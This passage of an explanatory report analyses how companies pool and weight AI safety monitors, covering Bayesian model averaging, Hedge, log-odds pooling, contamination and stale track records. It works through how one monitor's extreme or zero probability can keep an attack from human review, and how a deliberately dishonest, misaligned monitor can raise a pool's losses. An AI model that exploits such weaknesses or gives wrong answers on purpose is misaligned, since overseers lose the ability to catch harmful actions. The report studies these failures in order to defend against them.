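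A bootstrap can make weights look somewhat less stable than they are, because resampling adds random variation to what is already in the data. But this is unlikely to explain why the weights so often swing from near-certainty about one answer to near-certainty about another.

### Why different models make it worse

Oelrich and colleagues then worked out what drives the instability, for two linear regression models. Such a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs and treats the rest as noise. If B is the Bayes factor between the two models, its logarithm varies from one dataset to another with variance

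Var(ln B) = r·d²/σ² + r²·k/2

Here σ² is the noise variance that both models assume, and r is the true noise variance divided by σ². The squared difference between the two models' best available predictions, summed over all cases, is d². The flexibility the models don't share is measured by k, which is roughly the number of adjustable parameters in each model whose effects the other can't reproduce.

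So overconfidence is likely when the models make very different predictions (d is large), are flexible in different ways (k is large), or underestimate the noise (r is above one). Doubling r doubles the part that comes from different predictions and quadruples the part that comes from flexibility.

The size of d matters a great deal. Suppose two models are equally wrong, have no unshared flexibility and assume the right amount of noise. With 200 cases, the formula gives:

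| Typical difference between predictions, in standard deviations of the noise | Standard deviation of ln B | Chance that one model has over 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 14.1 | 75% |

A similar formula applies to monitors, which judge yes-or-no outcomes instead of predicting numbers. If an action is harmful with true probability q, that case adds q(1 − q) times the squared difference between two monitors' log-odds to the variance. (For the fair coin and the models 0.2 and 0.8, this comes to (ln 4)², as it should.) The formula has no term for flexibility if the monitors are fixed before the test. Two monitors' scores can drift far apart by chance if the monitors often disagree strongly, but not if they nearly always agree.

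This is awkward for defence in depth, which needs monitors that differ. A company might pair a model that reads transcripts with a probe of the agent's internal activations, hoping they will miss different attacks. If it then weights them by BMA, their differences make it more likely that one of them will get nearly all the weight by chance. Oelrich and colleagues discuss an older recommendation to compare widely different models that "stake out the corners in the model space". They think this works if one can fill the space between the corners with many more models. With only a few models, as in most real pools, they expect the weights to be overconfident.

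The danger is greatest when all the models are badly wrong, even though the formula doesn't directly include how wrong they are. This is because two models that are both close to the truth must be close to each other.

Models can also look more alike than they are. The economic models differed from the base version only in a few fixed parameters, but their weights were still unstable. Oelrich and colleagues extended the formula to models that predict several things at once, and found that a large difference on one combination of outcomes can be enough to make the weights unstable. They cite earlier work on a related economic model, in which errors in forecasting employment almost entirely determined the overall score, although central banks care less about employment than about most of the other variables. A monitor could likewise get its weight from its performance on routine actions that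 the company hardly worries about.

### Resampling the monitors' record

A company can run the same bootstrap on its monitors with very little computation, because it already has their probabilities saved. It draws 200 cases with replacement from its 200 scored cases, recalculates the weights, and repeats this many times. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, found 100 resamples sufficient in all their applications.

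Suppose again that the difference between A and B on a single case has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Leaving C aside, A would have more than 99% of the weight in about 58% of resamples, B would in about 7%, and neither would in the remaining 35%. A's average weight would be about 0.8. A still looks like the better bet, but the support for it is much weaker than a weight of 0.9975 suggests.

Huggins and Miller propose computing each model's BMA weight on many resamples of the dataset and using the average. They proved that when two models are equally wrong, the ordinary BMA weight of either one ends up near 0 or near 1, each with probability one half. The averaged weight can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if each resample is as large as the original dataset, and it settles at one half if the resamples are suitably smaller. When one of the models is correct, the averaged weights are only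 slightly less extreme than the ordinary ones.

If the company's testers wrote 200 synthetic attacks from 10 templates, it should resample whole templates, just as Oelrich and colleagues resampled blocks of time. Attacks from the same template are near-copies, so resampling them individually would make the weights look too stable. Resampling can't show how the monitors would do on an attack that isn't in the record, so a monitor that gets the most weight in every resample may still be wrong.

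### When the weight stays on bad models

In the cases so far, BMA eventually found the nearest model, but Grünwald and van Ommen found a case where it put its weight on worse and worse models as the data grew. The right answer in their regression problem was a flat line at zero. Half of the data points lay exactly on the line, all at the same spot, and the other half were scattered around it with random noise. The pool contained 51 models, from a constant, which included the flat line, up to complicated curves. Every model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. BMA gave more weight to the complicated curves and predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the noiseless points, it did very well.

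This happens because a mixture of wrong models can be nearer the truth than any one of them, which Grünwald and van Ommen call bad misspecification. For the fair coin, an equal mixture of models that give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.8 is exactly right. In their experiment, each curve described the data poorly, but the mixture could be very confident at the noiseless spot and less confident elsewhere, which no single model could do. The mixture therefore had a low log loss even though nearly all the weight was on bad models. Over roughly the first 100 points, its total log loss was even lower than the flat line's. If the models and starting weights had been right, a lead that large would have had a probability below one in ten trillion.

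This is consistent with the rule that a BMA pool can't beat its best member over the whole record. The flat line is the best model for future data, but the pool has so many adjustable curves that some will always fit the past data better.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen". BMA did recover at very large sample sizes, although recovery took longer when they added more complicated models to the pool. They didn't prove that it would never recover with an unlimited number of models. In the longer first version of the paper (2014), they write that standard Bayesian methods are fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. They also report that cross-validation and other common ways of choosing a model had serious problems on the same data.

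Three fixed monitors can't get stuck this way. If the cases keep coming from the same source, the monitor with the lowest expected log loss eventually gets nearly all the weight. This danger applies more to a company that tries thousands of prompts and settings and uses the same cases to adjust them and to weight them.

### Using BMA without a true model

Many people use BMA while knowing that all their models are wrong. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) accepts that M-open is the more realistic assumption in economics and still recommends BMA. It quotes the statistician George, who argues that BMA can predict better than a single selected model even when every model is wrong. Gelman (2024), in a blog post on work by Oelrich and colleagues, says he is almost never interested in the probability that a model is true. He thinks averaging flawed models for prediction makes sense,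 but he finds that stacking seems to work much better than BMA for a pool of separate models.

In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) reviews the subject, which he describes as new and fast-moving. He writes that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule almost never hold in practice, and that collecting more data generally doesn't fix misspecification. The result can also depend heavily on a few unusual observations, since under log loss one confident mistake can erase a lead that A built over 200 cases.

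Jewson also presents a justification for Bayesian weights that doesn't require a true model. For a pool with equal starting weights, the BMA weights are the ones that minimize

(weighted average of the models' total log losses) + (KL divergence of the weights from equal weights)

Anyone who considers this a sensible goal can accept the weights, whether or not any model is true. The weights collapse because the second part of the formula, a penalty for moving away from equal weights, can never exceed ln N (1.10 for three monitors), while the differences in total loss keep growing. After 200 cases, equal weights score 65.3 on this measure, and putting all the weight on A scores 61.1.

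But the formula doesn't include the loss of the combined forecast, so a monitor gets no extra weight for being right where the others are wrong. BMA therefore chose D, the code monitor, although an equal mix of D and E would have had a much lower log loss. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes weights that depend on how well the mixture predicts. They settle on one model if that model is the true source, and stay spread over several if the misspecification is serious.

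## Can a model dominate by stating extreme probabilities?

Even with equal weights, one model in a log-odds pool can outweigh all the others by giving a probability close enough to 0 or 1. A linear pool prevents this because each model's weight limits how far it can move the result.

Suppose a company gives five monitors equal weights and sends an action to human review if the pooled probability of harm is above 0.2. Four monitors give an action a 0.6 chance of being harmful. The fifth, F, gives it 0.0001. The linear pool is

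(4 × 0.6 + 0.0001)/5 = 0.48

so a human reviews the action. In log-odds, 0.6 becomes 0.405 and 0.0001 becomes −9.21, and the weighted average is

L = (4 × 0.405 − 9.21)/5 = −1.52

This converts to a probability of 0.18, so nobody looks at the action.

If F outputs a probability of one in a billion instead, the linear pool stays at 0.48 and the log-odds pool falls to 0.02. F can move the linear pool only between 0.48 and 0.68, but it can move the log-odds pool to any value between 0 and 1. Even if the other four monitors were at 0.9, F could pull the log-odds pool below the cut-off by outputting one in seven million.

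F can cause a false alarm in the same way, though a false alarm usually does less harm than a miss. If the others output 0.01 and F outputs 0.999999999, the log-odds pool is 0.62.

### The veto

A probability of exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so a single answer of 0 makes the whole log-odds pool 0. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the *veto effect*. It counts it as a disadvantage of linear pooling that a member can't veto an outcome it finds unacceptable. In a pool of monitors, though, F's veto rules out that the action is harmful, so the pooled probability of harm is 0 even if every other monitor gives a high one.

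A model with any weight above zero can veto the others by giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Monitor C had a weight of only 0.00005 after 200 cases of Bayesian model averaging (BMA). A probability of one in a billion from C moves the pool's log-odds by about 0.001, but a probability of 0 makes the pooled probability 0. If one model gives 0 and another gives 1, the formula is undefined, and Peng and colleagues return 0.5.

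A stated 0 may just be the result of rounding, since a model that answers in whole percentages can't write 0.3%. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, and the six chat models gave rounded figures 91% of the time on one set of questions.

### Why people still defend log-odds pooling

A model sometimes gives an extreme probability because it has information the other models lack. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has checked the first bed and another has checked the second. Each gives the bed it checked a 0.04% chance and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The log-odds approach, extended to three outcomes, gives that bed 94.6%, but linear pooling gives it only 50%.

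F might likewise have recognized the transcript as a drill by the company's own security team. If all five monitors had independent evidence, multiplying their odds would give about 0.0005, and the log-odds pool's 0.18 would be much too high.

Log-odds pooling also handles new evidence consistently, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* points out. Suppose two equally weighted monitors put the probability that an action is harmful at 0.1 and 0.5, and the company then finds evidence that is four times as likely if the action is harmful than if it is not. The log-odds pool is 0.57 whether the company updates each monitor before pooling or updates the pool afterwards. The linear pool is 0.55 if the company updates the monitors first and 0.63 if it pools first.

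Some rules are designed to favour extreme probabilities. Peng and colleagues tested one that gives a forecast more weight the closer it is to 0 or 1. It combines 0.5 and 0.02 into 0.125, whereas the linear pool gives 0.26.

The defence fails if F's probabilities don't match how often actions are harmful. Suppose 5% of the actions F rates at 0.0001 are harmful. F's answer should then count as 0.05, which would put the log-odds pool at 0.43, well above the cut-off.

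The defence is also weak if all five monitors read only the same transcript. F then has no evidence the others lack, so its 0.0001 is just a different reading of the same text. Averaging several readings makes sense if their errors are moderate, but in a log-odds average one extreme misreading can outweigh four sensible readings.

### What happens to the weights afterwards

Suppose the action was an attack and the company finds out. F's log loss is 9.2 nats, and each of the others loses 0.5. BMA can take away nearly all of an overconfident model's weight after one such outcome. Even if F had held 98% of the weight, with the rest split evenly among the others, it would drop to 0.8%. If F had assigned the attack a probability of exactly 0, its weight would fall to zero, and no later success could raise it.

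But log loss also rewards extreme answers as long as they are right. Suppose F gives each of 1,000 harmless actions a 0.0001 chance of being harmful, and a more cautious monitor, G, gives each 0.01. F's total loss is 0.1 nats and G's is about 10, so under BMA F has about 21,000 times G's weight. If F then gives an attack 0.0001 and G gives it 0.6, F still has 3.5 times G's weight. G overtakes F only after a second attack with the same probabilities, which leaves G with about 1,700 times F's weight.

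Hedge with the Brier score reacts much more slowly, because the Brier score can't exceed 1. In the five-monitor example, F scores 1.00 on the attack and the others each score 0.16. At the theoretically recommended learning rate for five monitors and 10,000 cases, about 0.036, F's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.195. F would have to make 107 such mistakes for its weight to fall to 0.01.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between bad answers. F would have scored 0.98 if it had said 0.01 and 1.00 if it had said one in a billion. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* argues that a pooling method should treat differences between probabilities as the scoring rule does, which pairs linear pooling with the Brier score and log-odds pooling with log loss. Log-odds pooling is a bad match for weights learned from the Brier score, because an extreme answer has a large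 effect on the pool but, when wrong, scores barely worse than a less extreme wrong answer.

None of this happens if the company never learns about the attack, and in the example F's answer had kept the action from being reviewed.

### How overconfident are language models?

A model is *calibrated* if the claims it gives an 80% chance turn out true about 80% of the time, and *overconfident* if they turn out true less often. Michael and colleagues, who registered their main analyses in advance, asked 11 models questions from six sets. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

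One of the sets, LifeEval, allows precise control of difficulty. The model is told a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. As the questions got easier, the models tended to become underconfident. Across this set, the reasoning models were almost perfectly calibrated on average, with a stated confidence of 53.5% against a true figure of 54.2%, while the chat models stated 66.5% against a true figure of 52.8%.

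Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also vary a lot. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several leading models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. The same stated confidence can therefore correspond to quite different accuracy in different models.

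Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 suitable for the test, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. Some of this gap probably comes from selection, because a model that picks the problems with its highest estimates will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

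The estimates still contained information. A conjecture that the model settled had a higher estimate than one it didn't settle about 71% of the time. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found something similar for football forecasts by seven model versions. The result rated most likely was correct 49.8% of the time in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest. The paper found no consistent bias in the stated probabilities, but it averaged the seven versions' probabilities first, which could hide overconfidence in individual versions.

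The training that turns a language model into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this training. The training and the chat format together raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 15.8 percentage points. The models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's, depending on how the researchers asked.

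A model's stated probability may also refer to a different outcome than the one it was asked about. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models about 300 prediction-market questions and found them wrong 15% to 32% of the time when their confidence was above 90%. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave at least 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the questions resolved to yes, yet GPT-5.2 got 65% of them right, so it must often have answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that answer. Calibration scores that treat these figures as the probability of "yes" make the model look far worse than it was. A company that made the same mistake with a monitor would read "harmless, 99% sure" as a 0.99 chance of harm.

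### Weighting votes by confidence

Some systems collect verdicts instead of probabilities and weight each vote by the model's stated confidence. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* with 14 models, each of which had to pick the better answer in 350 pairs. Confidence-weighted voting and ordinary majority voting were both right 80.00% of the time, compared with 77.43% for the best single model. The weakest model was right on only 20% of the pairs, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 74 points.

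Weighting each vote by its confidence limits a very confident model's influence, because no vote can count for more than 1. In the example with F, the four votes for "harmful" count 0.6 each, so they beat F's vote for "harmless" by 2.4 to 0.9999. If votes counted in proportion to their log-odds, F would win by 9.2 to 1.6. Weighting by confidence often gives the same result as an unweighted vote, since a vote at 95% confidence counts only slightly more than one at 85%.

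Confidence can also help choose among repeated answers from one model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) took 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano and found that weighting votes by confidence beat majority voting across its eight tasks combined. But in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), weighting changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.5 percentage points, depending on the model's training. It lowered accuracy for a model that used only a few different confidence levels. Even a model that is calibrated on average may be unable to tell its better attempts from its worse ones.

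### Clipping, the median and recalibration

The simplest protection against extreme answers is *clipping*, which replaces any probability below a minimum with that minimum, and does the same at the top. The table shows the pooled probability of harm when four monitors say 0.6 and F gives one of three extreme answers:

| Method | F says 0.0001 | F says one in a billion | F says 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
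| Linear pool | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Log-odds pool, clipped at 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Log-odds pool, clipped at 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The company has to clip each monitor's answer before pooling. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, clip the pooled forecast instead, at 0.05 and 0.95, to keep its log score finite. That works for them because they use linear pooling. In a log-odds pool, F would already have pulled the result down to 0.02, and raising it to 0.05 by clipping wouldn't trigger a review.

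Clipping discards some justified confidence, but a monitor needs a very long record to justify a probability like 0.0001. Suppose F has called 300 actions almost certainly harmless and has been right every time. A monitor that was wrong on 1% of such calls would still have about a 5% chance of the same record. A minimum of 0.01 therefore seems reasonable for F until it has a much longer record.

The median goes further, since it doesn't depend on how extreme F's answer is, but it also discards the answer of a lone monitor that is right. If four monitors give an attack a probability of 0.01 and one gives it 0.999, the median is 0.01, while the linear pool is 0.21, just high enough to trigger a review. The median is therefore a poor choice for a company that runs several monitors hoping that one will catch what the others miss.

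*Recalibration* uses a model's record to correct its estimates. One common method multiplies the model's log-odds by a factor that the company fits to past cases. If the factor for F is 0.5, its 0.0001 becomes 0.01, and the log-odds pool rises to 0.36. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested would need a further correction, because all its estimates were at least 50% and multiplying the log-odds by a positive factor can't bring them below 50%. Subtracting a fixed amount from the log-odds can, and it preserves the information in the estimates' ranking. Neither correction changes an answer of exactly 0, so the company still needs clipping. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use a method that needs no past cases. They show the model its own answer as if a user had written it, then ask how likely it is to be right.

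The pooled probability may need recalibration too. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combined several language models' answers using a statistical model that learns how reliable each one is. The combined answers had an average confidence of 99.1% but were right 76.9% of the time. The language models agreed on wrong answers more often than independent errors would produce. Linear pools can need correction even when every member is calibrated, according to work by Ranjan and Gneiting that Peng and colleagues cite.

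Recalibration works only if the past cases are about as hard as the new ones. Michael and colleagues found underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones. If a company fits the correction to synthetic attacks that are easy to spot, it may conclude that its monitors are too cautious and adjust their probabilities to be more extreme, when harder attacks require making them less extreme.

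## When is a good track record a poor guide to the next case?

Past scores are useful for setting weights only if the past cases resemble the next one, and often they don't. A forecaster may have seen the answers to old questions during training, and a monitor may have got its score on easy cases. A model can also get worse after building up a large lead, or give wrong answers on purpose. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) and Hedge can then give most of the weight to the wrong model, even when the weights are calculated correctly.

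### Answers the model has already seen

The best way to score a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the results. That can take months or years, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, so researchers usually run a *backtest* instead. They ask the model about past events and assume that it uses only information available beforehand. But if an event happened before the model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends, the model may remember the result. Researchers call this *contamination* or leakage.

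In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction site that uses play money. Ten were frontier models run on AI companies' servers, and five were small models run on a local machine. On the main set of 208 questions, the frontier models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.254. The small models' average forecast scored 0.345, which is 35.8% worse.

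Douven then scored the models on 94 questions that resolved after all the training cutoffs. The frontier models scored 0.312 and the small ones 0.340, a gap of only 8.9%. The frontier models did much worse than before, while the small models did about as well. The gap was still just 13.4% on the 48 questions that came from the main set, so the other 46 don't explain most of the change.

The ranking of individual models also changed a lot. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.53, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 2nd to 9th and GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 6th to 13th, while LLaMA 3.1 8B, one of the small models, rose from 14th to 6th. Douven warns that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

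Under the Hedge weighting rule, with the Brier score and the recommended learning rate, Claude Opus would have ended the 208 questions with about 1,600 times the weight of LLaMA 3.1 8B because of the contaminated scores. But LLaMA scored better on the 94 later questions.

Even a vague memory of the result can improve a score considerably. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would have given 0.4 to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves its answer halfway to 1, it says 0.7 and scores 0.09, which removes three quarters of the error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive the general rule that moving a fraction w of the way to the truth removes 1 − (1 − w)² of the Brier score. The benefit is largest on questions with surprising answers, because a forecast made without the leaked information would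 have scored badly.

### Fresh knowledge can look like leakage

Leaked answers may not explain all of the drop that Douven found. A model usually has more information about the months just before its cutoff, which helps it forecast events soon after the cutoff but helps less with later ones. Its scores can therefore get worse over time even without leaked answers.

Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorized the results. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale. They also proved that backtest scores alone can't distinguish leakage from fresh knowledge, no matter how many questions the backtest includes.

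Distinguishing leakage from the effects of outdated knowledge takes outside information, such as the scores of a comparison model that hasn't seen the answers and whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. Douven's small models are a poor comparison because they are weaker and most have older cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie found that using too weak a comparison model makes leakage look larger than it is. With a better-matched model, they found no significant leakage in five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious. In a separate test, they found a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5, whose advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff.

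Remembered answers don't help a model forecast new events, but fresh knowledge does for a while after the training cutoff. If the frontier models' lead came mostly from fresh knowledge, a company could reasonably give them more weight on next month's questions, but would have less reason to do so on questions about events two years away.

Using only questions from after the official cutoff isn't completely safe either. Paleka and colleagues found that stated cutoffs are unreliable, and that search tools can reveal later information even when restricted to old pages. In one of their tests, a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

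### One lucky guess can look like a hundred

Paleka and colleagues also describe how a forecaster can do well on a benchmark by gambling. In 2023, a forecaster could have picked a winner for the 2024 US presidential election and based all its forecasts about American politics in 2025 on that guess. It would have had roughly an even chance of an excellent score, and a better chance of topping the rankings than one whose forecasts reflected the uncertainty.

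Suppose 100 questions all depend on who wins a single contest. A cautious forecaster gives each answer a probability of 0.5. A bold one guesses the winner and gives 0.95 to each answer that follows from that guess. If the guess is right, the bold forecaster gains 0.64 nats per question over the cautious one, or 64 nats in all, when 4.6 would be enough to give it 99% of the weight the two share. It gets this lead from only one guess that mattered.

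### Feedback that is late or missing

Waiting for real outcomes avoids contamination, but the first outcomes to arrive may be unrepresentative. Suppose a firm has 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by 2030?", and 20 of the events will happen. Forecaster H gives each one 0.2 and forecaster J gives each one 0.5. By the end of 2026, eight of the events have happened. No question can resolve to "no" before the deadline, so the firm's record contains only the eight questions that resolved to "yes". J leads by 7.3 nats, and BMA gives it about 1,500 times H's weight. Once all 100 questions have resolved, H leads by 19 nats.

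Backtests can have a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If it could be scored in 2025, the answer had to be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set were there only because the event had happened early.

With monitors, as in apple tasting, some outcomes are never observed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a version of this called the selective labels problem, in which a new decision system is judged using data from decisions made under the old one.

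Missing feedback is worse if the company records every unflagged action as harmless. In the earlier example, the pool at first didn't flag attacks that A rated at 0.01 and C at 0.9. Learning that one of these actions was an attack raised C's weight relative to A's by a factor of 90. If the company instead records the action as harmless, A's weight relative to C's rises by a factor of 9.9, because A gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and C gave it only 0.1. Each undetected attack then makes it harder for C to stop the next one.

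A company can avoid this error by leaving unchecked actions out of the record, or by sending a random sample of unflagged actions to reviewers. The random sample is better because reviewers can find attacks that A missed, but if attacks are very rare, a small sample will usually contain none.

### A good average from easy cases

A monitor can have the best average and still be the worst at catching attacks, even if every label is correct. Suppose the company scores its three monitors on 1,000 actions, of which 990 are routine and 10 are attacks disguised as ordinary bug fixes. Their average log losses, again invented, are:

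| Monitor | 990 routine actions | 10 disguised attacks | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.273 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.318 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.349 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A typically gives a disguised attack a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.22 from B and 0.67 from C. The company's cut-off for human review is 0.2, so A alone would typically miss the attack and either of the others would catch it. But A's small advantage on each of the 990 routine actions outweighs its large disadvantage on the 10 attacks, so it leads B by 30 nats and C by 50, and BMA gives it essentially all the weight.

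The result also depends on how many attacks the testers included. If 30 of the 1,000 actions had been disguised attacks instead of 10, C would have had the lowest total loss and about 90% of the weight, even though the monitors were the same. Testers usually choose the share of attacks for convenience, so it is a bad basis for deciding which monitor to trust.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) gives a real example of this kind of reversal. The monitors check users' requests to an AI model and flag harmful ones. Karne tested them on 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions that differed in how plainly they stated the harm, and set every monitor to flag 1% of harmless requests. On the plainest versions, a monitor called Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% and another, gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged 76%. But the AI model refused 635 of those 647 requests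 anyway, so catching them made little difference.

The model would answer 340 of the requests in their least plain versions. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of those and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 55%. A company that had weighted the two monitors by their results on plain requests would have favoured Llama Guard 3, which missed almost all of these 340.

Sometimes the important cases are so rare that the test set has none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that a model's harmful outputs are often rare enough to escape ordinary testing but would still occur at the scale of real use. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, a test of 1,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of including one, while a million outputs in real use would include about ten. Weights based on a test with no harmful outputs would not reflect how well the monitors catch them.

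### How long a failing leader stays in control

Even an accurate record can go out of date. The agents that a monitor checks may start using new tools, or attackers may find a weakness in the monitor. The company may also move A to a newer version of the underlying model but keep the weight that was based on the old version's record.

Suppose the company has scored A and B on 1,000 cases, with A's average log loss 0.03 nats below B's. A's total lead is

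1,000 × 0.03 = 30 nats

Conditions then change, and A becomes worse than B by 0.5 nats per case. If B is as good as before, A now typically gives the right answer a probability of only 44%, so it does worse than a monitor that always says 0.5. After s more cases, A's lead is

30 − 0.5s

The lead reaches zero when s = 60, so A keeps more weight than B for about 60 cases after it has become worse than useless. In general, the delay is the old average lead per case times the number of past cases, divided by the new average deficit per case, so a longer record makes the company slower to notice that the leader has failed. With 10,000 past cases instead of 1,000, A's lead would have been 300 nats and the delay 600 cases.

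With a learning rate of one, the weight shifts abruptly from A to B. A still has over 99% of it after 50 cases but less than 1% after 70. A lower constant rate makes A's majority smaller, but B still doesn't overtake A until the 60th case, because A keeps the majority as long as its total loss is lower. With a rate of 0.1, A has 95% of the weight when conditions change and gradually falls to 50% by the 60th case, so B has some influence throughout.

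BMA's guarantee allows this, because the roughly 30 nats that the pool loses by following A only use up what A had gained earlier.

The pool also takes longer to shift weight to C when the track record is longer. In the earlier example with 200 scored cases, the pool missed the first two attacks that only C recognized and flagged the third. With 1,000 scored cases and the same average losses, it would have missed the first 11, even if the company had discovered each one afterwards.

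These delays count only scored cases. If reviewers check one action in 50, a delay of 60 scored cases lasts for 3,000 actions.

A combination can be slow to shift to the better model even if conditions don't change, because one model may take longer to learn. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) had two models predict *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One model used only the previous character and the other used the previous two, which gave it more patterns to learn. The one-character model was better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats). The two-character model was better from then on, but BMA didn't start to follow it until about character 310,000.

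Van Erven and colleagues attribute the delay to BMA's assumption that the same model is best at every stage. They proposed a version that allows the best model to change, and it switched almost immediately in the same test. An older rule called fixed share also shortens the delay by moving a little weight back to the trailing models after every case.

### A model that is wrong on purpose

Every model discussed so far has been honest, even if inaccurate. But a monitor that is itself a misaligned AI might deliberately give wrong answers. *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) works out how much damage a dishonest adviser can do to a pool, using a mathematical model studied in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020).

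The pool has two experts, who start with equal weights and answer yes or no in each round. The honest expert is right with probability μ. The dishonest one always knows the right answer and wants to make the pool's loss as large as possible. The pool's forecast is a linear pool of the two answers, which is their weighted average with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Its loss is the distance between that forecast and the right answer. After each round, Hedge uses the right answer to update the weights, with a constant learning rate.

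If the pool listened only to the honest expert, its average loss would be 1 − μ. A dishonest expert that has to fix all its answers in advance can't raise the long-run average above this level. But Bayraktar and colleagues proved that one that can react to earlier rounds can do more damage. The worst-case average loss is then

above 1 − μ and at most 1 − μ²

If the honest expert is right 90% of the time, the worst-case loss is above 0.10 and at most 0.19, so the dishonest expert can increase the loss but can't double it. If the pool halves an expert's weight after each mistake, the paper's formula gives a worst-case loss of at least 0.115.

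This is consistent with Hedge's guarantee, because with a fixed learning rate η, the ηT/8 term allows the pool up to η/8 of extra loss per round, however long the record becomes.

Lowering the learning rate as the record grows fixes this problem. Bayraktar and colleagues use √(8 ln 2/t) in round t, which is about 0.24 in round 100 and 0.024 in round 10,000. They proved that the worst-case average loss is then again 1 − μ in the long run. Their proof uses a bound on how far the pool's total loss can exceed the honest expert's. The bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds and holds for any sequence of answers, including dishonest ones. After 10,000 rounds, the excess is at most about 118, or 0.012 per round.

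The repair works only if the pool receives the correct answer after every round, which a company running monitors can't count on. Even then, with an excess of 118 over 10,000 actions, the pool could let through more than 100 attacks that the honest monitor had correctly identified.

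## How often do today's models make the same mistakes?

The value of keeping several models depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Researchers have measured this overlap for hundreds of language models, mostly on exam questions and on judging other models' answers. The models share far more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent, and on several tests a vote of nine models did no better than the best of the nine. When the best model is wrong, some other model is often right, but it is hard to know which one.

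### Measuring shared mistakes

The agreement rate between two models is a misleading measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree most of the time even if their errors are independent. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 82%, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%.

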